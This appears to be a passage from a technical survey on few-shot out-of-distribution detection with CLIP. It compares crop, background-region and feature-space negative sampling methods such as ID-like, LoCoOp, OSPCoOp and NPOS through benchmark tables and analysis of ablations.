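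### Results on the usual test sets

Bai and colleagues report a four-shot average FPR95 of 26.08% for ID-like, 12.2 points better than the best earlier few-shot method they tested. This average covers only iNaturalist, Places and Texture. They report SUN separately because they found images of known classes in it, and ID-like's FPR95 on SUN is 42.03%. Including SUN raises the average to 30.07% and reduces ID-like's lead over the same earlier method to 6.9 points. The table shows FPR95 on all four sets.

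| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | 30.9 | 37.6 | 44.7 | 57.8 | 42.7 |
| CoOp, 4-shot, run by Bai and colleagues | 35.4 | 37.1 | 45.4 | 43.7 | 40.4 |
| ID-like, 4-shot | 9.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| CoOp, 4-shot, run by Zeng and colleagues | 19.0 | 29.6 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 33.8 |
| Local-Prompt, 4-shot | 9.7 | 20.4 | 29.4 | 51.2 | 27.7 |

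ID-like's whole improvement over MCM comes from iNaturalist and Texture. It is within a point of MCM on Places and clearly worse on SUN. Bai and colleagues suggest that the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs often contain plants, animals and textures, so the crops resemble iNaturalist and Texture. SUN and Places show whole scenes, which small crops rarely do, so the negatives cover these two test sets poorly.

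Local-Prompt has a lower, and so better, average than ID-like (27.66% against 30.07%), but the two sets of experiments are hard to compare. The result for CoOp, which uses no negatives, differs by 6.6 points between them, much more than the gap between the two methods. The most likely reason is that Zeng and colleagues scored CoOp with patch features as well. Their 16-shot figure for it (30.7%) is close to the 30.0% that Miyai and colleagues obtained with the GL-MCM score. Compared with CoOp in the same set of experiments, ID-like improves by 10.3 points and Local-Prompt by 6.2.

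In their direct comparison with ID-like, Zeng and colleagues report a lower figure for their own method, 26.29%. This figure doesn't measure the effect of crops alone, because it comes from a variant that uses trained global prompts from LoCoOp, which takes its negatives from background patches.

More training images improve detection only slightly, if at all. ID-like's four-set average is 31.8% with one image per class and 30.1% with four. Local-Prompt's is 27.7% with four, 27.3% with eight and 28.3% with sixteen. Neither method loses accuracy on the known classes. ID-like classifies 68.3% of ImageNet correctly with one image per class, and Local-Prompt 74.2% with sixteen, compared with 67.0% for untrained CLIP.

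### How much the crops contribute

These results compare complete methods, which also differ in their prompts and scores. Zeng and colleagues ran two ablations that bear on the negatives themselves, both with four images per class. One adds the terms of the loss in turn, and the other changes how the training images are altered:

| Ablation | Setting | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
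| Loss terms | Positive loss only | 30.85 | 92.90 |
| Loss terms | With negative loss | 29.27 | 93.27 |
| Loss terms | With negative loss and diversity term | 28.77 | 93.48 |
| Alterations | None | 28.97 | 93.31 |
| Alterations | Random crops | 28.77 | 93.48 |
| Alterations | Gaussian noise | 30.76 | 92.96 |
| Alterations | Cutout (blanking out part of the image) | 33.21 | 92.52 |

The negatives and the diversity term together lower FPR95 by 2.1 points in the comparison of loss terms, but using crops lowers it by 0.2 points in the comparison of alterations. The complete method has the same figures in both comparisons, so the discrepancy must come from the baselines.

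Zeng and colleagues describe one baseline as training with the positive loss alone and the other as training without augmentation. The first presumably still crops each image and trains on the eight best crops, while the second probably trains on whole photographs. If so, replacing whole photographs with positive crops makes detection about 1.9 points worse, and adding negative crops recovers slightly more than that. The method has no other source of negatives, so it is unclear what the negative loss received in the baseline without augmentation, or whether it was active at all. The 0.2-point gain over this baseline seems the more relevant figure for deciding whether to use crops.

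A difference that small could easily be chance. The complete four-shot method scores 27.66% in the main results and 28.77% in the ablations under the same stated settings, an unexplained difference of about a point. The individual test sets are more informative. Compared with no augmentation, crops lowered FPR95 from 11.2% to 9.4% on iNaturalist and from 50.4% to 49.4% on Texture, but raised it from 23.3% to 24.2% on SUN and from 31.0% to 32.1% on Places. The ID-like results split the same way, with objects and textures on one side and scenes on the other.

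The other two alterations, adding noise and blanking out a square, do worse than no alteration. They probably make the negatives too easy to recognise, like the noise that Hendrycks and colleagues added to known images. Crops have less of this problem because the positives are crops too. The lowest-ranked crops may still be slightly recognisable if they tend to be smaller, since enlarging them to CLIP's input size makes them blurrier.

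### Ears, sky and tennis balls

Bai and colleagues value a crop of a husky's ear as a negative because it has husky-like features without being recognisable as a husky. But the crop still shows part of a husky, so by the definition of the task a detector should not reject it. In Local-Prompt, this conflict affects individual patches, because training moves the ear's patches towards the husky prompt when the ear appears in a positive crop and moves very similar patches away from that prompt when it appears in a negative crop.

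The number of negatives per image affects how often this happens. Local-Prompt's FPR95 rose from 28.8% to 30.0% when Zeng and colleagues kept the eight lowest-ranked crops out of 24 instead of one. They suggest that too many negatives may confuse learning. The lowest-ranked third of the crops will often include parts of the dog, so mislabelled negatives are a plausible cause. ID-like keeps an eighth of its crops and still works, perhaps partly because of its loss. Local-Prompt uses the standard form of the loss, which pushes hardest on negatives that still look like a known class, such as the ear. Nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the two losses.

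Giving the negatives too much weight also hurts detection. Local-Prompt's FPR95 stays between 28.5% and 28.8% for weights from 2 to 10 on the negative loss, but rises to 47.4% at a weight of 50, which is worse than MCM, a method that needs no training.

A crop of pure sky is a safe negative for the husky, but the model learns little from it about wolves, because CLIP already gives empty sky a low similarity to "husky". Selecting the lowest-ranked crops favours such easy cases, which conflicts with the aim of finding negatives that resemble the known classes. A stricter selection leaves fewer crops of ears and more of sky. Bai and colleagues present a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighbouring points together, as evidence that their negatives are close to the known images. The crops do lie near the known images in the plot, but all of them come from ImageNet photographs,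 and shared style could account for some of that closeness.

A crop may also show a different known class. If the husky has a tennis ball beside it, a crop of the ball will rank low for "a photo of a husky" and become a negative, even though "tennis ball" is an ImageNet class. Backgrounds carry the same risk. In a photograph of a pirate ship, Zeng and colleagues found that different negative prompts responded to the sky, the sea and the beach, but ImageNet also has the classes "seashore" and "sandbar". A single tennis ball among thousands of negatives probably does no harm. Beaches appear behind many different objects, so they would produce many mislabelled negatives from the same few classes, which is more damaging. Ranking crops by their highest similarity to any known class would avoid some of these errors but would make the negatives even easier.

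### Wolves among the dogs

Since these negatives are supposed to help with unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes, near-OOD tests are the fairest check. Later studies use the ten and twenty ImageNet classes that Ming and colleagues set against each other. ImageNet-10 includes the Greater Swiss mountain dog, and ImageNet-20 includes the grey wolf and the Arctic fox. Each serves in turn as the known data, with the other as the unfamiliar images. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection*, tested ID-like on them, and Zeng and colleagues tested MCM and Local-Prompt. The figures are FPR95:

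| Method | ImageNet-10 known | ImageNet-20 known |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| ID-like, 1-shot | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| ID-like, 4-shot | 34.9 | 73.2 |
| Local-Prompt, 16-shot | 3.9 | 6.2 |

ID-like is far worse than MCM. Two of ID-like's creators, Zongbo Han and Changqing Zhang, were among those who reported the results, so a careless or hostile replication is unlikely to explain them. Han and colleagues attribute the poor performance to overfitting. With ten classes and one image each, the 100 negative prompts are trained on 320 crops of only ten photographs. That may be too little variety, and the method might do better with fewer prompts. However, with ImageNet-20 as the known data, the result got worse when the number of photographs rose from 20 to 80, which overfitting alone does not readily explain.

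Local-Prompt improves on MCM in both directions, using 16 images per class. Its advantage may come from the crops, the patch-level prompts or the regional score, and the ablations don't measure their separate effects on near-OOD images.

### Later uses of crop negatives

Other work soon adopted the approach of *ID-like*. According to *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), most negatives in few-shot work now come from transforming known images, and random cropping is one of the main techniques. Two methods from 2025 combine the crops with words.

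Lee, Chen and Wu (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make 256 crops of each image and keep only the two least similar to the image's class, which should exclude most crops that show part of the object, such as an ear. With 16 images for each of 1,000 classes, this gives 32,000 negatives. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, groups the known classes into broader ones and writes short descriptions of their typical backgrounds. These descriptions help to choose negative labels from WordNet, a large database of English words. They also serve as alternatives to the known classes when the model classifies negative crops during training. The model can therefore match a crop of snow to a written description, whereas ID-like has to learn a vector for it. After training the class prompts, the method freezes them and uses the crops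 again to train a few extra vectors inside the image encoder.

With only the negative labels and no training, the average FPR95 on the usual four sets was 21.3%. Training reduced it to 16.0% with four images per class and 10.4% with sixteen. On the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD, in a version where the known images also vary in style, training with sixteen images per class reduced it from 66.5% to 51.4%. Lee, Chen and Wu tested the label selection and both training stages separately, but they did not test either stage without the crops, so the improvement might come mostly from ordinary training on labelled images.

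Han and colleagues use crops without training on them. Their method, RAP, searches WordNet for words that resemble the negative crops and differ from both the positive crops and the known class names. It turns the best 10,000 into prompts that compete with the known classes. For ImageNet-1k, a word with text vector $w$ gets the retrieval score

$$0.2\, \text{sim}_{\text{neg}}(w) - 0.2\, \text{sim}_{\text{pos}}(w) - \text{sim}_{\text{names}}(w)$$

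where $\text{sim}_{\text{neg}}$ and $\text{sim}_{\text{pos}}$ are average similarities over all negative and all positive crops. If every vector has length one, the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average crop, so the first two terms are

$$0.2\, w \cdot \left(\bar{z}_{\text{neg}} - \bar{z}_{\text{pos}}\right)$$

with $\bar{z}$ for the average image vector of each group. The 32,000 negative crops of the one-shot setting thus influence the search only through their average. One ear has practically no effect on it, but the differences between snow, boots and fences also disappear.

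This method provides the clearest test of what low-ranked crops add. Removing $\text{sim}_{\text{neg}}$ raised the average FPR95 from 18.4% to 21.3% on the usual four sets, and from 21.3% to 32.4% on three near-OOD pairings of small ImageNet subsets. The near-OOD effect is large, whereas ID-like performs poorly on the same kind of data. This suggests that the crops contain useful information that gradient training on a few images does not extract.

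However, RAP also adapts during testing. It adds words that match test images it treats as unfamiliar, and the range of scores used to pick them differs between test sets. On the usual sets, choosing that range in advance would require knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will appear. Without adaptation, the average FPR95 is 23.0%, and Han and colleagues did not repeat the crop-removal experiment in that setting.

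## Background regions as negatives

A background negative is the part of a training image that does not show the image's class. It is used in training either as patch features or as a new picture with the object painted over. Background methods divide the image into the object and its surroundings. If the division is correct, no part of the object becomes a negative, whereas a low-ranked crop from a photo of a husky may still show the dog's ear.

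A model can use an object's surroundings as a shortcut for recognising it. Most photographs of boats also show water, so training that moves the "boat" prompt closer to these photographs also moves it closer to water. The model may then accept a picture of empty sea as a boat. The classification loss does not prevent this, because the shortcut gives the right answer on the training images. Xu, Xiang and Liang (2025), in *Overcoming Shortcut Problem in VLM for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, see such shortcuts as a major reason why CLIP accepts unfamiliar images.

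### Patches that do not match their class

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, find the background with CLIP itself. For each of the 196 patches of a training image, their method ranks all 1,000 known classes by similarity. A patch $i$ counts as background if the image's own class $y$ is not among the top $R$:

$$J = \{\, i : \text{rank}_i(y) > R \,\}, \qquad R = 200$$

"Siberian husky" might rank first on a patch of the husky's face, fortieth on a patch of its leg, behind many other breeds, and 600th on a patch of fence. Only the fence patch becomes a negative. The rank limit has to be large because ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, any of which may match a patch of fur better than the correct one.

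Training then asks for a flat prediction on every background patch:

$$L = L_{\text{CoOp}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} H(p_j), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_j$ contains the softmax shares of the known classes for patch $j$, and λ is 0.25. This moves the learned class prompts away from fences and snow.

The entropy $H$ is highest when all shares are equal, so this loss has the same ideal prediction as outlier exposure, but its gradient is smaller for patches that strongly match a known class. The derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k(\log p_k + H)$ here and $p_k - 1/K$ in outlier exposure. For the wolf's shares of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006, the derivatives for "husky" are 0.16 and 0.61 respectively. The smaller gradient probably limits the damage from mislabelled negatives. For example, a tennis ball beside the husky counts as background under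 the ranking rule, but if its patch clearly matches the class "tennis ball", the loss hardly changes the model's prediction.

Miyai and colleagues report these FPR95 figures, all with a GL-MCM score that gives the global and patch parts equal weight:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 15.2 | 30.4 | 38.9 | 57.9 | 35.5 |
| CoOp, 1-shot | 21.3 | 31.7 | 40.4 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
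| LoCoOp, 1-shot | 24.6 | 25.6 | 34.0 | 49.9 | 33.5 |
| CoOp, 16-shot | 14.6 | 28.5 | 36.5 | 43.1 | 30.7 |
| LoCoOp, 16-shot | 16.1 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 42.3 | 28.7 |

The improvement over CoOp comes mostly from the two scene collections, SUN and Places, while results on iNaturalist get slightly worse. Crops helped on iNaturalist and Texture but not on scenes. Patches of sky, water and grass resemble the images in SUN and Places, so each kind of negative seems to help most with the test images it resembles.

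With 16 images per class, accuracy on the known classes falls from 72.1% to 71.7%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that grass can help identify a dog, so a model that ignores grass loses a useful clue.

With $R = 0$, every patch becomes a negative, including those on the object, and detection suffers. Results are stable once $R$ reaches 200. Even at $R = 980$, where only about one patch per image counts as background, LoCoOp remains far better than CoOp, so a few clear examples of background seem to provide much of the benefit.

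### When the split is wrong

The same model that is being corrected also decides what counts as background, and it makes mistakes. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show photographs in which large parts of the object end up among the negatives. This happens more often when the model is unsure of the image's class. They also divided the training images into two groups by uncertainty, and LoCoOp detected unfamiliar images much less well after training on the uncertain group. (Uncertain photographs may also be worse examples of their class, so the wrong patches need not be the only cause.)

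The ranking rule may also miss the backgrounds most likely to act as shortcuts. If CLIP already associates snow with huskies, "Siberian husky" may rank among the top 200 classes for a patch of snow, in which case the patch will not become a negative.

Self-Calibrated Tuning (SCT) keeps the ranking rule but reweights the loss. With $p$ for the model's share for the correct class of the whole image, the loss for one image is

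$$L_{\text{SCT}} = (1-p)\, L_{\text{CoOp}} - \lambda\, p\, \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} H(p_j)$$

When $p$ = 0.9, the classification term has a weight of 0.1 and the background term 0.9λ. When $p$ = 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2λ. The background term's weight relative to the classification term is therefore 36 times as large for the more confident image. But all patches of an image share the same weight, so a patch of fur wrongly treated as background in a confidently recognised photograph has more influence than before.

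Yu and colleagues report that SCT lowers the average FPR95 by 3.9 points with one image per class and by 3.0 points with sixteen. With sixteen images per class, using both of SCT's weights gave an average FPR95 of 26.5%. Using only one gave 29.3% or 28.9%, depending on the weight, which is hardly better than LoCoOp's 29.5%.

Other groups have since rerun both methods while testing their own: Lu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FA*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*. The last two papers share several authors. The table shows average FPR95 on the usual four sets:

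| Experiments by | LoCoOp, 1-shot | SCT, 1-shot | LoCoOp, 16-shot | SCT, 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 34.9 | 31.1 | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | 32.5 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 27.3 |
| Cai and colleagues | 32.3 | 33.6 | 29.0 | 27.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 35.5 | 38.7 | 30.6 | 29.3 |

The 16-shot improvement holds up but shrinks to between 1.2 and 1.7 points. With one shot, SCT did worse than LoCoOp in two of the three reruns, so that improvement does not hold up. One-shot results also vary a great deal with the choice of training images. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, SCT's 1-shot average had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

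### Background pictures without the object

OSPCoOp, the method of Xu and colleagues, replaces the ranking rule with a segmentation model and turns the backgrounds into complete pictures. It works in three steps:

1. Grounded SAM, which can outline an object given its name, makes a mask of the known object. LaMa, an inpainting model, fills the masked area to match the surroundings, so a harbour with a boat becomes an empty harbour. LaMa takes no written prompt, unlike methods in which a language model chooses the replacement. A filter based on CLIP's responses then discards about half of the pictures, mainly to remove those with traces of the object.
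2. The remaining pictures serve as negatives. The method makes further negatives by repeating small pieces of the object across a whole picture, for example a tile of husky fur.
3. During training, one loss term applies to the global features of these pictures. Another applies to patches and uses the masks to tell the model which regions of an image to ignore.

As in CoOp, training changes only 16 prompt vectors. Xu and colleagues report the following results with the GL-MCM score. The first five columns of figures are FPR95:

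| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp, 1-shot | 17.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 | 51.6 | 31.2 | 92.5 |
| OSPCoOp, 1-shot | 18.1 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 41.1 | 27.7 | 93.8 |
| LoCoOp, 16-shot | 17.1 | 25.2 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 28.4 | 93.3 |
| OSPCoOp, 16-shot | 15.3 | 18.3 | 25.7 | 41.3 | 25.1 | 94.8 |

With sixteen images per class, the improvement over LoCoOp again comes mainly from scenes. With one image per class, it comes mainly from Texture, where LoCoOp's result differs by 13 points between the two settings.

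The comparison with CoOp is less reliable. CoOp's 16-shot average in these experiments is 39.1%, compared with about 31% elsewhere, and is worse than its 8-shot result. Setting both of OSPCoOp's extra loss terms to zero should reproduce CoOp, but gives 32.8%, which seems the better baseline.

From that baseline, the patch term alone lowers FPR95 to 28.5%, the whole-picture term alone to 25.4%, and both together to 25.1%. Most of the benefit thus comes from the new pictures. In a separate ablation, the empty backgrounds accounted for nearly all of that benefit. FPR95 was 32.5% without added pictures, 29.8% with the repeated pieces, and 24.8% with the backgrounds. Adding the repeated pieces to the backgrounds did not help further.

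Xu and colleagues also tested how much the accurate masks contribute. When they separated the regions with LoCoOp's ranking rule instead, FPR95 rose only from 25.1% to 26.4%. The objection to the ranking rule is correct, but the rule's errors seem to do little harm once the model also trains on complete background pictures.

Training the other methods on the same pictures also narrows the gap. In the 1-shot setting, CoOp improved from 38.8% to 31.4% when trained on OSPCoOp's negatives, matching LoCoOp, while LoCoOp hardly changed. Xu and colleagues then added pictures of known objects pasted onto other backgrounds, such as a husky in front of a brick wall. With both kinds of picture, LoCoOp reached 28.3% and OSPCoOp 27.8%. The extra training data therefore explain most of OSPCoOp's 1-shot advantage.

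### A test made of backgrounds

Ordinary test sets do not show whether a model relies on the background to recognise objects, because it can mistake an unfamiliar photograph for a known class for many reasons. Xu and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-Bg by removing the known objects from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and filling the gaps, which left 48,285 images. If a detector still accepts a picture of a harbour as in-distribution after the boat has been removed, the background is the likely reason.

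Most of the trained methods tested did worse on ImageNet-Bg than zero-shot MCM and GL-MCM. This is good evidence that fitting prompts to a few labelled photographs makes models rely more on shortcuts, as the boat example suggests.

The test is less suitable for measuring OSPCoOp's own progress, because its images were made with the same inpainting procedure as OSPCoOp's training negatives. OSPCoOp could recognise them by any visible artefacts left by LaMa. Its improvement on SUN and Places, which contain real photographs, shows that it has learned more than to recognise these artefacts, and its 16 prompt vectors have little capacity to memorise them.

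Some pictures in ImageNet-Bg look unnatural, and others still show part of the object. Xu and colleagues used a filter to make a cleaner version, ImageNet-Bg(S), with 24,863 pictures. The filter relies on CLIP's responses, so it also removes some valid pictures that are especially likely to trigger a shortcut. For this reason, Xu and colleagues recommend using both versions.

As with crops, some backgrounds show known classes. Removing a boat from a photo of a lake may leave a picture of ImageNet's "lakeside" class, which the detector should accept.

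### Learned background prompts and other refinements

LoCoOp defines background only by what it does not match. Mambo, the method of Cai and colleagues, adds a learned prompt that contains no class name and is meant to represent background in general. Each patch gets a background score $b_i$, its similarity to this prompt. The method then adjusts the score using the patch's similarity to the correct class:

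$$b_i' = b_i\left[(1-p) + p\,\Delta_i\right]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ runs from 0 for the patch most similar to the correct class to 1 for the least similar, and $p$ is again the model's share for the correct class. The adjustment therefore matters most when the model recognises the image. A patch becomes a negative if its score exceeds

$$\theta = \bar{b} - \alpha(2p-1)\sigma$$

where $\bar{b}$ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that image. With α = 1 and $p$ = 0.9, the threshold lies 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and most patches become negatives. With $p$ = 0.2 it lies 0.6 above the mean, and few do. Where SCT reduces the weight of doubtful backgrounds, Mambo also takes fewer patches from them. It is less clear how the background prompt learns. In the training loss it affects only which patches pass the threshold, and a hard threshold passes on no gradient.

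Cai and colleagues report an average FPR95 for Mambo of 30.4% with one image per class and 25.3% with sixteen, compared with 32.3% and 29.0% for LoCoOp. Part of the difference may come from the detection score, because Mambo uses Local-Prompt's regional score with the background prompt in the denominator. Local-Prompt, which trains on crops, did worse than Mambo with one image (34.1%) but slightly better with sixteen (24.9%).

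Li and colleagues adjust the weight of each patch separately. They argue that grass behind a dog needs stronger suppression than an aeroplane behind a dog, because dogs often appear on grass. Their measure is the attention between a patch and CLIP's global feature. If $r_i$ is the patch's share of the attention, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5\,p\,r_i}}$$

For a confidently recognised image, a patch with 1% of the attention gets a weight of 0.51, and one with 20% gets 0.73. The weights therefore differ noticeably only if a few patches attract much of the attention. Adding the weights to LoCoOp reduced its 16-shot FPR95 from 30.6% to 28.1%. A second addition discourages the model from telling two known classes apart by patches where the objects look alike, such as the ears of a husky and a wolf. It improved LoCoOp by only 0.5 points.

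*Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (AAAI 2026) also draws positives and hard negatives from each training image while keeping CLIP frozen. MCM compares images to text, and the paper's detection score adds a comparison from text to image. The paper reports consistent improvements on ImageNet-1k in several few-shot settings and introduces two benchmarks for studying how the variety of the known classes affects detection.

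### The wolf in the snow

Background negatives have an obvious limitation with near-OOD images. A wolf may stand in the same snow as a husky, and a model that has learned to ignore the snow still has to tell the two animals apart. These are FPR95 figures for the two small sets of similar ImageNet classes, from *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues:

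| Method | ImageNet-10 known | ImageNet-20 known |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, zero-shot | 5.6 | 11.9 |
| LoCoOp | 28.2 | 34.4 |
| SCT | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| GOOD | 5.7 | 16.1 |
| OSPCoOp | 5.4 | 5.2 |

LoCoOp and SCT do much worse than zero-shot CLIP. The ranking rule may partly explain this, since ranks are not very informative with only ten classes. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that LoCoOp also did worse than MCM with all 1,000 classes known, by 1.5 points on SSB-hard and 3.3 on NINCO.

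That paper's method, GOOD, starts from LoCoOp and penalises the average difference between the trained model's outputs and those of untrained CLIP. The penalty is stronger on images where CLIP is confident. On the usual four sets, GOOD reduced LoCoOp's 1-shot FPR95 from 34.6% to 31.2%. On SSB-hard and NINCO, its results are within 0.05 points of MCM's. The penalty therefore prevents the damage on these two sets, but the background negatives bring no improvement over untrained CLIP.

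OSPCoOp is the exception in the table. It matches MCM in one direction and clearly beats it in the other. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the mask-guided patch term and say that the background pictures contribute less on similar classes. Their explanation fits the limitation, because the masks direct the model's attention to the animal.

### Describing the known classes better

Lu and colleagues reject such negatives. They argue that features from a few regions of the training images can hardly cover the endless variety of unfamiliar images, and that training should instead produce a fuller description of the known classes.

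Their method, FA (forced prompt learning), uses two copies of "a photo of a" for each class. One copy stays frozen and the other is trainable. With $s^f_k$ and $s^o_k$ for an image's similarities to the trainable and original prompts of class $k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FA}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^f_y/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s^f_k/\tau} + m\sum_k e^{s^o_k/\tau}}, \qquad m = 3$$

With $m$ = 0 this is CoOp. At the start of training the two copies are identical, so even a perfectly classified husky has a share of only 1/4 and a loss of log 4 = 1.39. Since the original prompt cannot change, the loss can fall only if the trainable prompt matches the husky better than "a photo of a husky" does. Lu and colleagues expect the trainable prompt to pick up details that the class name leaves out. An unfamiliar image should lack these details and match both prompts about equally well. The original prompts compete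 with the trained ones much as negative prompts would, but the method uses no negative images.

Lu and colleagues ran all methods in the next table themselves, with 16 images per class and the GL-MCM score. OpenImage-O, NINCO and ImageNet-O are cleaner than the usual sets. The figures are FPR95:

| Method | Usual four, average | SUN | Texture | OpenImage-O | NINCO | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
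| CoOp | 31.8 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 32.2 | 72.0 | 67.4 |
| LoCoOp | 28.9 | 22.4 | 43.4 | 33.9 | 75.2 | 68.1 |
| SCT | 27.3 | 20.0 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| FA | 25.7 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 32.1 | 65.6 | 63.1 |

On the three cleaner sets, LoCoOp and SCT are no better than CoOp, which uses no negatives, and on NINCO they are two to three points worse. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that background negatives generalise poorly. FA improves on CoOp by 6.4 points on NINCO and 4.2 on ImageNet-O. With one image per class, FA averages 27.8% on the usual four sets, compared with 31.6% for SCT.

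FA's lead on the usual sets depends on Texture, and on SUN it is nearly eight points behind SCT. Lu and colleagues attribute this gap to known classes that appear in SUN's photographs. A detector that recognises known classes better would do worse on such images, but the gap could also arise because background negatives resemble scenes.

The difference between the methods was largest on EuroSAT, a collection of small satellite images of land use. With EuroSAT as the known data, FA's result with the MCM score was 40.0%, while the better of LoCoOp's two results was 78.7%. A satellite image of a forest or a pasture has no object to separate from a background, so there is little background for LoCoOp's rule to pick out.

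Li and colleagues tested both approaches again on the usual four sets. With one image per class, FA had an FPR95 of 29.9% and Mambo 35.1%. With sixteen, they were almost equal at 27.3% and 27.1%, though FA was again far ahead on Texture and far behind on SUN. When Li and colleagues added their own patch losses to FA, its 16-shot FPR95 fell to 26.1%. The two approaches can therefore be combined, although the improvement is about as large as the variation between training runs.

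## Negatives sampled in feature space and decoded into images

Crops and backgrounds can only show what is already in the training photographs, so a photograph of a husky may supply snow but not a wolf. Other methods therefore sample negatives in feature space, where the model represents each image as a point and the husky images form a cloud. A negative is a point just outside this cloud, where an image of something husky-like might lie even if no such photograph exists. Some methods train on the point itself, and others use a diffusion model to decode it into an image.

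Of these methods, only NPOS trains a vision-language model. The others train ordinary image classifiers or object detectors, although those that generate images use CLIP's text space to do so. Most of the results below are therefore only indirect evidence about CLIP.

### VOS: the unlikely edge of a Gaussian

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. Their method, virtual outlier synthesis, repeats three steps during training:

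1. From 1,000 stored features per class, calculate the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes.
2. For each class, draw 10,000 points from $N(\mu_k, \Sigma)$ and keep the one with the lowest density.
3. Train the model to tell these points from real features.

For the last step, the model computes the energy $E$ of each point from its class logits and passes it through a small trained network φ:

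$$p(\text{known} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(z))}}$$

The loss is −log p for a real feature and −log(1 − p) for a sampled one. VOS needs only feature vectors, so the same rule can also produce negatives from text.

A low-density negative still satisfies the requirement of nearness, because in 512 dimensions it lies only 12% further from the mean than an ordinary husky. A typical draw from a 512-dimensional normal distribution is about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 draws is only about 25.4 away. In one dimension, the least likely of 10,000 draws is almost four standard deviations from the mean, far from the typical draw.

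Coverage is harder because the wolf lies in one particular direction from the husky mean, and only about three in a million random directions have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with any given direction. VOS will almost never sample a wolf, so it has to rely on the model learning that anything too far from the mean is unfamiliar, whatever the direction.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors. With the 20 object types of the PASCAL VOC collection as known classes and objects from another collection, COCO, as unfamiliar ones, they compared several kinds of negative under the same loss:

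| Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7 |
| Known features plus Gaussian noise | 68.0 |
| Known features plus learned noise | 66.7 |
| Pure Gaussian noise | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |

Using noisy copies of known features as negatives works far worse than using no negatives, probably because many of the copies still lie inside the class and are therefore mislabelled. Pure noise, generated without regard to the classes, provides almost half of the gain from VOS. On ordinary classification with CIFAR-10 as the known data, VOS had an average FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 33.0% for the energy score on the same kind of network trained without negatives.

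### NPOS: the loneliest training features

A class cloud need not look like a Gaussian. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, drop this assumption and use distances between training features instead. NPOS works as follows:

1. Scale the features to length one and measure the distance from each to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
2. Take the features with the largest distances as boundary points.
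3. Add Gaussian noise to each boundary point many times (1,000 in the best setting).
4. From each set of candidates, keep the one whose $k$-th nearest training feature is furthest away.

Suppose five husky features lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, and $k$ = 2. Their distances to the second-nearest neighbour are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so 6 is the boundary point. If the noise produces candidates at 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, their distances are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. NPOS keeps 7.5 and discards 4.5, which the noise moved back towards the other huskies.

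The feature at 6 may be a husky photographed from an unusual angle, in which case the point at 7.5 could be an even more unusual image of a husky. The selection step also compares candidates only with each other. In the theory behind NPOS, a candidate is an outlier only if its density falls below a fixed threshold, but the practical version has no such threshold. *OVOR* (2024), which uses the algorithm for models that learn new classes over time, notes that NPOS can therefore return points that lie among the training data.

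### NPOS on CLIP

Tao and colleagues fine-tune the last two blocks of CLIP-B/16's image encoder and keep the text vectors fixed. One loss moves each image's features towards the text vector of its class, and another uses a small network to separate real features from sampled ones. After training, they discard this network and use the MCM score, so the negatives can help only by changing the image features.

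With 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes as the known data, the average FPR95 on the usual four sets was 24.7% for untrained MCM and 5.8% for NPOS. An ablation varied the epoch at which the negatives were introduced. Training lasts 20 epochs, so starting them at epoch 20 amounts to leaving them out, and FPR95 was then 32.7%. Fine-tuning alone therefore made CLIP worse at detection, and NPOS's improvement over MCM came from adding the negatives.

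The 5.8% somewhat overstates NPOS's performance. Over five runs each, NPOS averaged 7.4% and VOS 18.3%, so NPOS still has a clear lead. With 600 noisy candidates per boundary point instead of 1,000, NPOS's FPR95 rose to 19.3%.

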